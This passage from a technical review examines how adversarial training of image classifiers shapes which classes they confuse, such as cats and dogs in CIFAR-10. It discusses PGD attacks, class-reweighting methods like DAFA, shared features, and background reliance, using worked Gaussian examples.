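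This lowered the TRADES network's accuracy on cats from 29.4% under ordinary PGD to 26.2%, and on automobiles only from 80.6% to 80.0%. The effect was much larger for the HE network, whose probabilities are unusually even. With a constant of 50, its accuracy fell from 34.5% to 17.6% on cats and from 47.9% to 23.0% on deer. Ordinary PGD can therefore overestimate the robustness of weak classes.

The next table shows the results for the cat images. The last column is the difference between the two counts, with shares of the total in brackets.

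| Wrong label | Clean pictures | Under attack | Additional errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 88 (30%) | 254 (34%) | 166 (37%) |
| Frog | 64 (22%) | 139 (19%) | 75 (17%) |
| Bird | 43 (15%) | 82 (11%) | 39 (9%) |
| Deer | 38 (13%) | 113 (15%) | 75 (17%) |
| Airplane | 18 (6%) | 34 (5%) | 16 (4%) |
| Horse | 15 (5%) | 53 (7%) | 38 (8%) |
| Truck | 14 (5%) | 33 (4%) | 19 (4%) |
| Ship | 6 (2%) | 14 (2%) | 8 (2%) |
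| Automobile | 4 (1%) | 16 (2%) | 12 (3%) |
| All errors | 290 | 738 | 448 |

The network misclassified 290 clean cat images, 30% of them as dogs. Under attack it misclassified 738, 34% of them as dogs. The ranking of the wrong labels by frequency barely changed, with a Spearman correlation of 0.95 between the clean and attacked counts.

Some of this agreement is automatic. A cat that the network already misclassifies as a dog needs no perturbation, so it is likely to appear in both columns. The errors added by the attack are a better test. If they were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, each label would have gained about 50 cats. Instead, dog gained 166 and ship gained 8. The gains still have a correlation of about 0.90 with the clean errors. They are net changes, because the attack may also have moved some cats from one wrong label to another.

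The match isn't exact, since dog, deer and horse together account for 49% of the clean errors but 62% of the additional ones, while bird and airplane make up smaller shares of the additional errors. If we treat the additional errors as a separate sample, a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 75 cases. The resemblance between four-legged mammals seems to contribute more to the attack's errors than to ordinary mistakes. One possible reason is that some clean errors come from unusual pictures, such as a cat against a sky-like blue background, while an attack also works on typical cats.

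Another reason for caution is that PGD tends to reach wrong classes that already have a high probability, and Temperature-PGD strengthens this tendency. The counts show which labels this attack reaches, but others may also have been reachable within ε. Testing this would require measuring how often targeted attacks from each class to every other class succeed.

Medi and colleagues did part of this with targeted attacks on a ResNet-50 at ε = 2/255. Attacks targeting cat succeeded more often than attacks targeting deer, which fits their finding that networks often mislabel images as cat. However, Medi and colleagues report success rates for each target class, not for each pair of classes.

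Another test, which doesn't depend on where the attack leads, uses the boundary error (robust error minus clean error) in the results of Xu and colleagues. As a share of all correctly labelled pictures in the class, the attack changed the label of:

- 73% of cats
- 54% of dogs
- 37% of ships
- 30% of automobiles

The calculation leaves out clean mistakes, so they can't inflate these percentages. Even with them excluded, the more the network confuses one of the four classes without an attack, the easier that class's correctly classified pictures are to attack. These four classes are the extremes of CIFAR-10, so the relationship may be looser among the other six.

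"Orthogonal" is therefore too strong, because clean errors in adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks are a good guide to which classes are vulnerable and which labels their pictures receive under attack. This is plausibly because both kinds of error depend on how close a class's pictures lie to the boundary with a similar class. A method can still reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, adversarial training lowered the robust error on cats from 100% to 82.7% but tripled the clean error.

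### Corrupted photographs and hyperspectral images

A network's weakest class can change when the test pictures are altered, which suggests that class confusions are not a fixed property of the training data. Benz and colleagues tested a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 pictures altered by common corruptions such as fog, frost, blur and pixelation. Cat was still the weakest class under an adversarial attack, but dog was the weakest under most of the corruptions. With random noise, the network labelled many pictures of other classes as frogs, and its accuracy on real frogs was strikingly high.

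The network almost certainly had standard training, because its clean accuracy was 93.7%, while an adversarially trained network of the same design reached only 78.9%. Medi and colleagues ran a similar test on adversarially trained networks and found that the same classes stayed weak under corruption. Cat also continued to attract the most errors. Adversarial training may make the class pattern more stable, but the two teams used different networks and different measures of accuracy.

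The weakest class can change from cat to dog even if the network still confuses the same pair. If frost makes a network more likely to predict "cat", it will label more dogs as cats and fewer cats as dogs, making dog the weakest class. Images misclassified as frogs are harder to reconcile with a fixed set of confused pairs, because they come from classes that the network otherwise tells apart from frogs. So the confusions depend on the test images as well as the training data.

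Amerehi and Healy studied the causes of mistakes on ImageNet, using pictures that people had annotated for 16 factors such as unusual pose, size or colour. Standard and adversarially trained networks made similar types of mistakes. Changes in texture and style were a relatively smaller problem for the adversarially trained networks, which is some evidence that adversarial training changes the features networks rely on.

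The clearest evidence that adversarial training can change the pattern of errors comes from hyperspectral images, which record hundreds of narrow bands of light instead of the three colours in an ordinary photograph. A classifier uses these bands to identify what covers each patch of ground. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that the errors of adversarially trained networks converged on a single class. In images of Pavia University in Italy, the network labelled patches from many other classes, most often bare soil, as meadows. In images of the Salinas Valley in California, the errors converged on the class "grapes untrained". An attack concentrated the errors further.

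Zhang, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the loss of differences between spectra. They computed the average spectrum of each class and measured the angle between two spectra as

θ = arccos( μ(k) · μ(l) / (|μ(k)| |μ(l)|) )

where μ(k) and μ(l) are the average spectra of classes k and l. A smaller angle means that the two classes reflect light in more similar proportions. Under attack, the average angle between meadows and the other classes fell from 65.0 to 49.9 degrees, and for bare soil it fell from 70.7 to 54.2 degrees. Bare soil also lost much of its distinctive response in visible light, so its spectrum came to resemble that of vegetation.

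Unequal class sizes may also be part of the explanation. Some classes in these datasets are much more common than others, unlike in CIFAR-10, and a network may predict a common class when a perturbation removes the details it needs. Part of the remedy that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues propose gives rare classes more weight. The same diagrams for standard networks would strengthen the evidence by showing how much of the concentration adversarial training adds.

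Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did not find this concentration in two sets of ordinary satellite photographs, EuroSAT and SAT-4, where adversarially trained networks made mistakes more evenly across the classes. The difference between the two kinds of image suggests that the effect of adversarial training on confusions depends on which details separate the classes and how easily a small perturbation can erase them.

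## Why adversarial training widens the gap for similar classes

Adversarial training applies the same rule to every class but adds far more errors on cats than on automobiles. Xu and colleagues used a small mathematical model to show how this can happen. They replaced pictures with random points from two classes, which let them calculate the best classifier exactly.

### Two classes with different spreads

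Both classes are equally common, and the points in each follow a bell curve, one centred at −η and the other at η. The standard deviation of the class at η is K times that of the class at −η, where K is greater than 1. (Xu and colleagues call K a ratio of variances, but in their formulas it is a ratio of standard deviations.) In one dimension, a linear classifier is a threshold t. It assigns points below t to the compact class and points above t to the spread-out class.

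Standard training minimises the number of mistakes by placing the threshold where the two curves have the same height between their centres. If the centres are −2 and 2 and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, the condition is

(t + 2)²/2 = (t − 2)²/8 + ln 2

which gives t ≈ −0.34. The threshold is left of the midpoint because the spread-out class needs more room. The classifier mislabels 4.8% of the compact class and 12.1% of the spread-out class.

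Now suppose an attacker can move any point by up to ε = 0.5. The most damaging move is to the right for a compact point and to the left for a spread-out point. Counting robust errors is therefore the same as counting ordinary errors after both curves have moved 0.5 towards each other. Robust training picks the best threshold for centres at −1.5 and 1.5:

(t + 1.5)²/2 = (t − 1.5)²/8 + ln 2

This gives t ≈ −0.08, which is closer to the centre of the spread-out class. On unperturbed points, this threshold mislabels 2.8% of the compact class and 14.9% of the spread-out class.

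The threshold moves in this direction because the spread-out class gets less extra room when the curves are closer together. When the curves are far apart, the best threshold is about η(K − 1)/(K + 1) left of the midpoint, or a third of η when K is 2. Xu and colleagues prove that the threshold moves by at least ε(K − 1)/(K + 1), or 0.17 here, and the actual shift is 0.26. They saw the same shift in simulations with a linear classifier and a small neural network.

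The average clean error rises only from 8.5% to 8.8%, while the gap between the classes grows from 7.3 to 12.1 points. Xu and colleagues therefore reject the idea that larger gaps simply follow from lower accuracy. This result proves that a gap can grow without much loss of accuracy. But on CIFAR-10, their network's average clean error nearly tripled, so the result doesn't show how much of the gap there comes from a shifted boundary.

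In the example, robust training barely increased the confusion between the two classes, measured by the average of their error rates, but it put more of the mistakes on one of them.

### Weak features

Adversarial training raised the clean error of all ten CIFAR-10 classes, whereas this model predicts that the error of the compact class falls. Xu and colleagues address this mismatch by extending the model to include two kinds of feature. Strong features have class centres further than ε from zero. Weak features have centres closer than ε to zero, so an attacker can make the average point of one class look like a point of the other. A standard classifier uses both kinds, and a robust one uses only the strong features. Xu and colleagues prove that, in this extended model, adversarial training raises the error of the spread-out class by more than that of the compact class.

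We can add 80 weak features to the worked example, each with centres at −0.25 and 0.25. Together with the strong feature, they separate the classes as well as a single feature with centres at −3 and 3 would. The robust classifier uses none of the weak features, so its results stay the same.

| Classifier | Clean error, compact | Clean error, spread-out | Robust error, compact | Robust error, spread-out |
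|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, strong feature only | 4.8% | 12.1% | 12.3% | 17.9% |
| Standard, with 80 weak features | 1.3% | 3.0% | 92.5% | 47.8% |
| Robust | 2.8% | 14.9% | 7.8% | 21.5% |

With the weak features, the example looks much more like CIFAR-10. Robust training now raises both clean errors, by 1.5 and 11.9 points, and lowers both robust errors. The average clean error rises from about 2% to 9%, so the classifier confuses the two classes more often overall. Most of that increase comes from losing the weak features, and the shifted threshold determines which class's error rises more.

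The model still describes particular pairs such as cat and dog poorly. In it, after robust training, the spread-out class loses about five times as many clean points to the compact class as it gains from that class. If cats were hard mainly because they vary more than dogs, networks should label cats as dogs much more often than the reverse. But both Benz and colleagues and Tian, Kuang and colleagues found that confusions in CIFAR-10 are roughly symmetric.

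The model also has only two classes, so it can't be used to predict which wrong label a cat will get. In the model, a class is hard because of its own spread, so it doesn't account for cats being hard because dogs are another possible label.

### Distance between classes

*DAFA* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) keeps the two bell curves with unequal spreads but varies the distance between them to account for how similar the classes are. It proves that as the classes move apart, the harder class's error and the difference in error between the classes both fall, with or without an attack.

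They also show that, for reasonably well separated classes, the gap grows more under adversarial training if the classes are closer. The attack takes the same 2ε off any distance, and a close pair has less distance to lose. With standard deviations of 1 and 2 and ε = 0.5, the results are:

| Distance between centres | Gap in clean error, standard training | Gap in robust error, robust training |
|---|---|---|
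| 4 | 7.3 points | 13.7 points |
| 8 | 0.3 points | 0.7 points |

The distance between two classes, such as cats and dogs, is the same for both, so it cannot by itself make one harder than the other. In this model, that difference still comes from their unequal spread. In a dataset with ten classes, though, one class can have more close neighbours than another.

Lee and colleagues tested this by changing which classes a network learned alongside cats. They trained one robust network on cats and four other CIFAR-10 animals, and another on the same cat pictures and the four vehicle classes. Cat had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes in the first network and the highest in the second. Because this result comes from an intervention and not just a correlation, it is strong evidence that the cat pictures alone don't explain why cats are hard to classify in CIFAR-10.

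They then trained networks to tell birds from just one other class. Networks did worst on birds when the other class was deer, better when it was horse and best when it was truck, which matches the order of the distances between the classes in a TRADES network. The order was the same for standard and robust training. This gives some support to the least certain of DeepInspect's three pairs, bird and deer, since those two classes were harder to separate than birds and horses or birds and trucks.

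Across all ten classes, those farther from the others on average had higher robust accuracy. Robust accuracy had no apparent correlation with the variance within a class, which counts against variance as the main explanation. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with cats because it has only ten data points. Lee and colleagues also measured the distances inside trained TRADES networks. A network that confuses two classes will tend to represent them similarly, so a small distance could be partly a result of the confusion.

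Differences in starting difficulty don't fully explain the gap either. In Xu and colleagues' standard network, the clean error was 5.2% for horses and 6.1% for deer. Adversarial training added 4.6 percentage points for horses and 14.6 for deer. A theory based on distance could explain this if deer are closer to their neighbouring classes than horses are in the features that survive adversarial training.

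### Moving the boundary between neighbours

If most of the difficulty comes from similar classes, moving the boundary between cats and dogs should be more efficient than moving the one between cats and trucks. DAFA, a training method proposed by Lee and colleagues, moves the boundaries between similar classes by giving the harder classes more weight in the loss and a larger perturbation limit during training.

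Raising the limit for only one class helps that class, because training has to keep a wider margin around its points, which pushes the boundary away from them. In the first worked example, changing the limits from 0.5 for both classes to 0.8 for the spread-out class and 0.2 for the compact class moves the centres to 1.2 and −1.8 and the best threshold left to −0.38. The clean error is then 11.7% for the spread-out class, lower than after standard training, and 5.3% for the compact class.

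Lee and colleagues found the same effect in networks that classify birds and cats. The networks performed similarly on the two classes when the limits were equal, but when the limits differed, the class with the larger limit had higher accuracy both with and without an attack.

DAFA starts with 70 epochs (passes through the training data) of ordinary robust training. It then uses p(i, j), the average probability that attacked pictures of class i receive for class j. For every pair in which class i is harder than class j, meaning that p(i, i) is smaller than p(j, j), it transfers this amount of weight from j to i:

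λ · p(i, j) · p(j, j)

Every class starts with a weight of 1, and λ sets the overall strength of the adjustments. Suppose a network with three classes gives attacked cat images average probabilities of 0.60 for cat, 0.35 for dog and 0.05 for truck. Attacked dog images average 0.70 for dog and 0.04 for truck, and attacked truck images average 0.90 for truck. With λ = 1, the cat weight gains 0.245 from dog but only 0.045 from truck, and the dog weight gains 0.036 from truck. The final weights are 1.29 for cat, 0.79 for dog and 0.92 for truck. If the usual limit is 8/255, the new limits are about 10.3/255, 6.3/255 and 7.4/255.

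On CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues compared DAFA with plain TRADES, using an 18-layer ResNet and a strong automated attack. Robust accuracy on the worst class rose from 21.3% to 30.5%, while the average fell only from 49.8% to 49.1%. Clean accuracy on the worst class rose from 65.7% to 67.9%. Changing only the loss weights raised the worst class's robust accuracy to 28.1%, and changing only the perturbation limits raised it to 23.6%, so most of the gain came from the weights.

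The gains on other datasets were smaller. Worst-class robust accuracy rose from 7.7% to 10.7% on STL-10 and from 1.3% to 2.3% on CIFAR-100. Each CIFAR-100 class has 100 test pictures, so the gain there amounts to one more correct picture in the worst class.

These results show that how errors are divided between classes depends on the training objective as well as the data. They don't show that DAFA reduces class confusions, because moving the decision boundary away from cats and towards dogs can lower the error rate for cats while raising it for dogs. The average of the two error rates could stay the same or rise.

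### The effect of a larger perturbation limit

DAFA gives different classes different limits, whereas raising ε for every class at once removes more distance from all pairs. In the first worked example, if an attacker can move points by up to 1, raising the training limit from 0 to 1 lowers the average robust error from 25.3% to 23.0% but raises the spread-out class's robust error from 25.1% to 35.2%. The average falls because the compact class improves by more than the spread-out class worsens.

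Ma, Wang and Liu (2022), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, found this pattern in CIFAR-10 networks. They trained a 50-layer ResNet with four different limits on perturbation size, then attacked each version with perturbations of up to 16/255. They used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes the image in a single step chosen to increase the network's loss. The table gives the accuracy under attack.

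| Training limit ε | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | Average of all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0% | 17.5% | 39.9% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| 8/255 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 49.6% | 53.5% | 37.7% |
| 12/255 | 8.9% | 13.7% | 50.4% | 60.4% | 39.4% |
| 16/255 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 51.4% | 62.4% | 41.3% |

The network trained at 16/255 had seen perturbations of the size used in the test, yet its accuracy on cats was 4.2 points lower than that of the network trained at 4/255, a difference of 42 of the 1,000 test cats. Ma and colleagues report no error bars, so some of the drop may be variation between training runs, but accuracy on cats fell with each increase in the perturbation size used in training.

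They also found that the variance between classes grew with the training limit in other networks and under stronger attacks, but the spread did not always grow relative to average accuracy. For the 50-layer ResNet under FGSM, the standard deviation between classes rose from 39% to 48% of the average accuracy as the training limit went from 4/255 to 16/255. Under a 20-step PGD attack, it fell from 79% to 52%. The network trained at 4/255 had only 3.3% accuracy under PGD, so even small differences between classes were large relative to the average.

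Ma and colleagues support their results with another theorem about two bell curves. When the spreads are equal, their argument needs one class to be more common than the other. CIFAR-10 has equally many pictures of each class, so only the case with unequal spreads could apply to it, and that case has the same limitations as the model by Xu and colleagues. *CFA* (2023) similarly concludes from theory and experiments that training with strong attacks can harm classes with low clean accuracy.

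DeepInspect lacked this comparison between training limits. The comparison is evidence against the claim that class-level errors are independent of robust training, because a larger ε favours ships over cats. The results are for individual classes rather than pairs, so they don't show whether the confusion between cats and dogs grew with ε.

### Features shared by several classes

So far, this section has described closeness between classes with a single number. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) examine what close classes have in common. They call a feature "cross-class" if several classes share it, such as the wheels of automobiles and trucks, and "class-specific" if only one class has it.

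Wei and colleagues measure how much classes share features in the last layer of a network. In that layer, the score for a class is the sum of each feature's strength in the picture multiplied by its weight for that class. They list these products for the correct class of each attacked test picture, average the lists within each class, and compute the cosine similarity between the averaged lists for every pair of classes.

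In an invented network with three features (wheels, car roof and cargo bed), the list might be (3, 4, 0) for automobiles and (3, 0, 4) for trucks. The similarity is 9/25 = 0.36, and all of it comes from the wheels. If the wheels' contribution fell from 3 to 1 in both classes, the similarity would fall to 0.06. Wei and colleagues add up the positive similarities and call the total class attribution similarity (CAS). With ten classes, the sum has 90 terms because it counts each pair in both directions.

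The table shows CAS and accuracy under attack at three points in the training of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, which ran for 200 epochs. The best epoch is the one with the highest accuracy under attack, which was epoch 108 in the main run at 8/255.

| Training limit ε | CAS, epoch 10 | CAS, best epoch | CAS, last epoch | Robust accuracy, epoch 10 | Robust accuracy, best epoch | Robust accuracy, last epoch |
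|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 36.9% | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 29.8% | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 23.8% | 31.3% | 28.1% |

At 8/255, the average similarity between two classes rose from 0.19 to 0.28 and then fell to 0.10. After the best epoch, robust accuracy also fell on test pictures while it kept improving on training pictures, a pattern called robust overfitting. At 2/255, where robust overfitting is mild, Wei and colleagues found no significant difference in shared features between the best and last epochs.

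Their explanation depends on the loss. A network that gives all ten classes equal scores has a cross-entropy loss of 2.30. Suppose it learns to detect wheels, and this adds 2 to the scores for automobile and truck. The loss on a picture of an automobile falls to 1.13, because the network now gives less probability to the animals, ship and airplane. But detecting wheels can never bring the loss below 0.69, since automobile and truck would still share the probability equally. A feature that only automobiles have could bring the loss close to zero.

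Early in training, when the loss is large, features that similar classes share are useful because they help rule out the other classes. Wheels, for example, separate automobiles and trucks from the other eight. Later, most of the remaining loss on an automobile comes from the probability of "truck", and relying less on wheels is one way to lower that probability. This helps on training pictures, which the network can partly memorise, but it makes the other eight classes harder to rule out on new pictures.

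Wei and colleagues prove part of this for a simple linear classifier with three classes. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the others. When present, a feature has mean μ and standard deviation σ. Robust training stops using the shared features once the limit exceeds

ε₀ = ½(μ − σ/√π)

but it continues to use the class-specific features up to μ/2. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, these limits are 0.36 and 0.50. Between them, training discards the shared features even though using them would make the correct class more likely to beat any given rival under attack. The proof describes the end result of training at different limits, not the course of a single run, so it doesn't establish that networks learn shared features first and drop them later.

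Soft labels reduce the pressure on a network to drop features that similar classes share, such as the wheels of automobiles and trucks. An ordinary label puts all the probability on one class, while a soft label might give an automobile 0.85 for automobile and 0.10 for truck. In knowledge distillation, these probabilities come from another network, the teacher. A student trained on them no longer has to push the probability of "truck" to zero. In the three-class model, moving a share β of the loss to soft labels raises the limit for shared features to ½(μ/(1 − β) − σ/√π). With β = 0.1, the limit rises from 0.36 to 0.41. In real networks with distillation, Wei and colleagues found little difference in CAS between the best and last epochs.

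### Is the evidence about shared features causal?

Wei and colleagues found the same decline on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and with a small vision transformer, which does not rely on convolutions, so the pattern is probably not specific to one network. But they mainly compared different stages of training, and much else changes between epochs 108 and 200. For example, the learning rate dropped at epochs 100 and 150, and the network had more time to memorise its training pictures.

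CAS also doesn't track robustness very closely. At 8/255, CAS fell from 16.7 at epoch 10 to 9.0 at the end of training, while robust accuracy rose from 36.9% to 42.5%. Because Wei and colleagues compute CAS on attacked pictures, a more successful attack could change the features and lower the score. When a network's robust accuracy collapsed to nearly zero during training with single-step attacks, its CAS fell to 2.1. The loss of shared features could have caused the collapse, or something else could have caused both.

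Distillation preserved shared features and reduced robust overfitting, but it changes the whole training signal, so the features may not be the reason for the improvement. A more direct test would remove the shared features from the network at its best epoch and measure the drop in robust accuracy, or preserve them during later training without changing the labels.

High similarity between two classes means that the network uses the same features for both, but it doesn't show that the network confuses them. If Wei and colleagues are right, a network that stops using wheels might mistake automobiles for trucks less often and for ships or frogs more often. Comparing the confusion matrices at epochs 108 and 200 would show whether this happens.

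### How the data and the objective interact

The experiments by Lee and colleagues are the best evidence on how much the data and the training each contribute. In one, they gave cats different neighbours and kept the training method the same. In another, they gave birds and cats different limits, which changed the objective but not the pictures. Both changes affected which class had the most errors. The DeepInspect inference that confusions are "tied to the training data" is therefore only partly right, because it leaves out the objective.

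The data determine which classes are close, and the training objective affects how many errors that closeness causes and which differences between classes the classifier uses. Suppose one pair of classes differs only in a strong feature with centres at −2 and 2, and another pair differs only in the 80 weak features used earlier. All standard deviations are 1, and ε is 0.5. A standard classifier has an error rate of 2.3% on the first pair and 1.3% on the second. A robust classifier still has an error rate of 2.3% on the first pair, but it can do no better than guess on the second, with an error rate of 50%.

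Under this theory, robust training can therefore create a confusion that a standard network hardly has. The theory predicts that a confusion will persist only between classes that are also close in their strong features. Cats and dogs are plausibly such a pair, since they have similar shapes as well as similar fur. Bare soil and meadows in the hyperspectral images may be the opposite case, because a small perturbation removed much of the difference between their spectra.

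## Experiments that change the training data

Lee and colleagues turned cat from the hardest of five classes into the easiest by training the network on cats and vehicles instead of cats and other animals. They didn't change the cat pictures, so the result doesn't show what about CIFAR-10 makes networks confuse cats with dogs. Agreement between networks can't show this either, since they all learned from the same pictures and labels.

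"Comes from the data" can mean at least five things, and each predicts that a different change would help.

| Possible source of the confusion | Change that should reduce it |
|---|---|
| Cats and dogs look alike | None, as long as both classes remain |
| 32-by-32-pixel pictures hide the differences | Sharper pictures of the same animals |
| The network sees too few examples | More pictures of both classes |
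| Cats and dogs appear against similar backgrounds | New backgrounds behind the same animals |
| The label set separates cats from dogs | Merging the two classes or removing one |

Several of these could be true at once, and wrong or ambiguous labels are another possibility. The distinction matters because a developer can collect more pictures or change the backgrounds, but can't change how much cats resemble dogs.

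Low resolution can't be the only reason for large differences between classes. STL-10 has almost the same classes as CIFAR-10, but its pictures are 96 by 96 pixels instead of 32 by 32. After standard training, Tian, Kuang and colleagues measured a gap of 36.1 points between the best and worst class on STL-10, compared with 10.8 points on CIFAR-10. After adversarial training, the gaps under attack were 51.0 points on STL-10 and 52.8 on CIFAR-10. But STL-10 has only 500 labelled training pictures per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10, so having fewer examples may have cancelled out the benefit of sharper pictures. Shrinking the STL-10 pictures to 32 by 32 pixels and retraining would isolate the effect of resolution.

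### Retraining without dogs

Tian, Kuang and colleagues removed one class at a time from the CIFAR-10 training set and retrained a robust network on the other nine. Their attack made the network trained on all ten classes label 200 of the test cats as dogs. After retraining without dogs, the network labelled 119 of those cats correctly under attack.

Tian, Kuang and colleagues point out that the box of allowed changes around a picture probably contains several decision boundaries, so an attack that can no longer reach "dog" might reach "frog" or "deer" instead. For 119 cats, however, the attack didn't reach any other class. This suggests that these cats were vulnerable mainly because "dog" was one of the options, rather than because they were poor examples of cats.

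However, removing a class also makes the task easier. Suppose a network gives an attacked cat picture the probabilities 0.35 for cat, 0.40 for dog and 0.25 for frog. If we delete the dog score and rescale the others, cat rises to 0.58 and the label is correct, although the network has learned nothing new. One could measure how much retraining adds by keeping the original network, ignoring its dog score and repeating the attack. If that also rescued about 119 cats, the dog pictures had not harmed what the network learned about cats.

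The experiment also needs a control for variation between training runs. The 200 cats were failures of one particular network, and a second network trained on all ten classes would probably get some of them right by chance. Retraining without trucks and counting how many of the same 200 cats became robust would give a baseline. Removing trucks also removes a tenth of the training pictures and one of the wrong answers. Tian, Kuang and colleagues removed each class in turn, but each time counted only the pictures that the network had previously assigned to the missing class.

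The experiment by Lee and colleagues is better controlled because both of their networks chose between five classes. In both experiments, how hard cats were to classify depended on which other classes were present. Neither experiment can separate real resemblance from shared backgrounds, because removing the dogs also removes the sofas and lawns behind them.

### Planted and replaced backgrounds

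Tian, Kuang and colleagues ran a more specific test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on plain black backgrounds. They changed the backgrounds but kept the digits. They suspected that the uniform background was one reason robust networks exceed 95% accuracy under attack on MNIST but reach only 50% to 60% on CIFAR-10.

In one experiment, each digit had a coloured background in both the training and the test pictures. Some digits shared a colour. For example, 2 had the same background as 3 but not as 5. The colours had almost no effect on accuracy after standard training. After adversarial training, the errors under attack followed the colours completely, with the network confusing digits that shared a background. The effect was much weaker on unattacked pictures.

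This is the clearest case of a change to the data producing a particular set of confusions. The digits kept the same shapes, and the standard networks, used as a control, showed that the coloured digits had not simply become harder to read. The result also supports the prediction that robust training can create confusions that are rare in a standard network.

The planted colours made a 2 differ more from a 5, but they probably didn't make it more like a 3, since the backgrounds of 2 and 3 had matched in the original pictures too. A network that relies on the background can rule out digits with another colour, so its remaining mistakes are between digits with the same colour. A shared background can therefore put a pair at the top of the list of confusions even if the network makes fewer mistakes overall.

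The attack was also unrealistically strong. Tian, Kuang and colleagues raised ε from 0.3 to 0.5 to make the relations between classes easier to see. If colour values run from 0 to 1, as is usual for MNIST, an attacker with that limit can turn every picture into the same grey square by setting all its values to 0.5. A classifier can give that square only one label, so no classifier can be robust on more than one class. The experiment still shows which labels the attack reached in practice, but the size of the effect may be very different at the usual limit. Repeating the experiment at 0.3, with the colours assigned to the digits in several ways, would make the result much more convincing.

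Tian, Kuang and colleagues changed only the test pictures in CIFAR-10. They noticed that the cats a robust network classified most confidently under attack had pure white backgrounds. They then replaced the background of all 1,000 test cats with white and tested the same network, still trained on the original photographs, on the new pictures.

| Label given to the cat | Clean, original | Clean, white background | Attacked, original | Attacked, white background |
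|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (correct) | 710 | 742 | 262 | 403 |
| Dog | 88 | 59 | 254 | 136 |
| Frog | 64 | 63 | 139 | 116 |
| Deer | 38 | 13 | 113 | 80 |
| Airplane | 18 | 39 | 34 | 76 |
| Any other class | 82 | 84 | 198 | 189 |

The share of cats that the network classified correctly under attack rose from 26.2% to 40.3%, mostly because it labelled fewer of them as dogs. Tian, Kuang and colleagues conclude that the background matters greatly under attack but that predictions on clean images are not sensitive to it. The claim about clean images seems too strong, because the number of cats labelled as dogs fell by a third without an attack, compared with almost half under attack. The number labelled as airplanes more than doubled both with and without an attack, perhaps because a plain bright background looks like sky.

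The backgrounds clearly affect how often this network confuses cats with dogs, but there are other explanations for the improvement under attack. A white pixel has the highest colour values, so the attacker can only darken it, which removes half of the allowed changes in the background. Cutting out the cat may also have given it a sharper outline. Grey backgrounds would help test both explanations, since the attacker could lighten or darken them and they give less contrast with a white cat.

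More importantly, the experiment put only cats on white backgrounds. If white makes the network more likely to predict "cat", dogs on white backgrounds would be labelled as cats more often, and the average of the two error rates might not fall. The network also wasn't retrained, so the experiment can't show that different backgrounds in the training data would have prevented the confusion.

### Why robust networks may rely more on backgrounds

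*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) argues that adversarial training can make networks rely more on spurious features, such as backgrounds that predict the label in the training data without being part of the object. Researchers had often blamed such features for adversarial vulnerability, which would suggest the opposite effect.

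Their model predicts a number as a weighted sum of features, some belonging to the object (core features) and some spurious. If σ² is the average squared error without an attack, the average squared error under the worst attack of size ε is

σ² + 2cσε‖θ‖ + ε²‖θ‖², with c = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80

where θ is the list of weights and ‖θ‖ is the furthest that an attack of size 1 can move the prediction. Adversarial training therefore favours weights that keep ‖θ‖ small, even if some of them are on spurious features.

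Suppose a spurious feature always equals the core feature in the training data. A model could put a weight of 1 on the core feature, or 0.5 on each. The predictions on unaltered data are identical. The effect of an attack depends on how we measure its size:

- Under the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes, the attacker has to divide a fixed budget between the features. An attack of size ε moves the first model's prediction by ε and the second's by only 0.71ε, so using the spurious feature helps.
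- Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker can change every feature by ε at no extra cost. Both predictions move by ε, so using the spurious feature makes no difference.

The ℓ∞ result changes if the spurious feature is larger. If it is always three times the core feature, a weight of 1/3 on the spurious feature alone gives the same predictions, and an attack can change them by at most ε/3. A coloured background behind a digit may be such a feature, because it differs strongly between classes and covers most of the picture.

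Moayeri and colleagues tested these predictions on 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, ten for the ℓ2 norm and ten for the ℓ∞ norm, and on standard networks of the same two designs. In one test, they placed objects on new backgrounds, taken either from pictures of the same class or from pictures of random classes. The difference in accuracy between the two measures how much a network relies on the background to identify the class. Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks showed a larger difference than the standard networks, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks did.

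Moayeri and colleagues found a similar difference with Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In 95% of its training pictures, landbirds appear on land and waterbirds on water. They retrained only the last layer of each network on the training pictures, so the other layers kept what they had learned on ImageNet. When the birds were on the wrong background, all ten ℓ2 networks lost more accuracy than the standard networks, but only six of the ten ℓ∞ networks did.

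Adversarially trained networks are less accurate in general, which could exaggerate or hide such differences, so Moayeri and colleagues also compared the fraction of ImageNet accuracy that each network kept on other pictures. On pictures with blur, noise and other corruptions, which leave the link between object and background intact, the adversarially trained networks kept about the same fraction as standard ones. They kept a smaller fraction on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual places and positions. This comparison is a useful control, but ObjectNet changes the viewpoint and rotation of the objects as well as the background.

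The evidence is good for ℓ2 training but mixed for ℓ∞ training, which most of the research on CIFAR-10 confusions uses. Five or six networks out of ten is about what we'd expect if ℓ∞ training made no difference. The results also concern overall accuracy, so they don't show that robust networks confuse birds with deer because of shared backgrounds. Testing that would mean swapping the backgrounds of the two classes and retraining.

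In a separate experiment, Moayeri and colleagues gave most CIFAR-10 training pictures from five classes a slight red tint and most from the other five a slight green tint. The remaining pictures got the opposite tint. In the control, both tints were equally common in every class, so the tint gave no information about the class. The more reliably the tint predicted the class, the higher the network's accuracy under attack, as long as the test pictures were tinted the same way. This gain was up to four times as large as the gain in clean accuracy.

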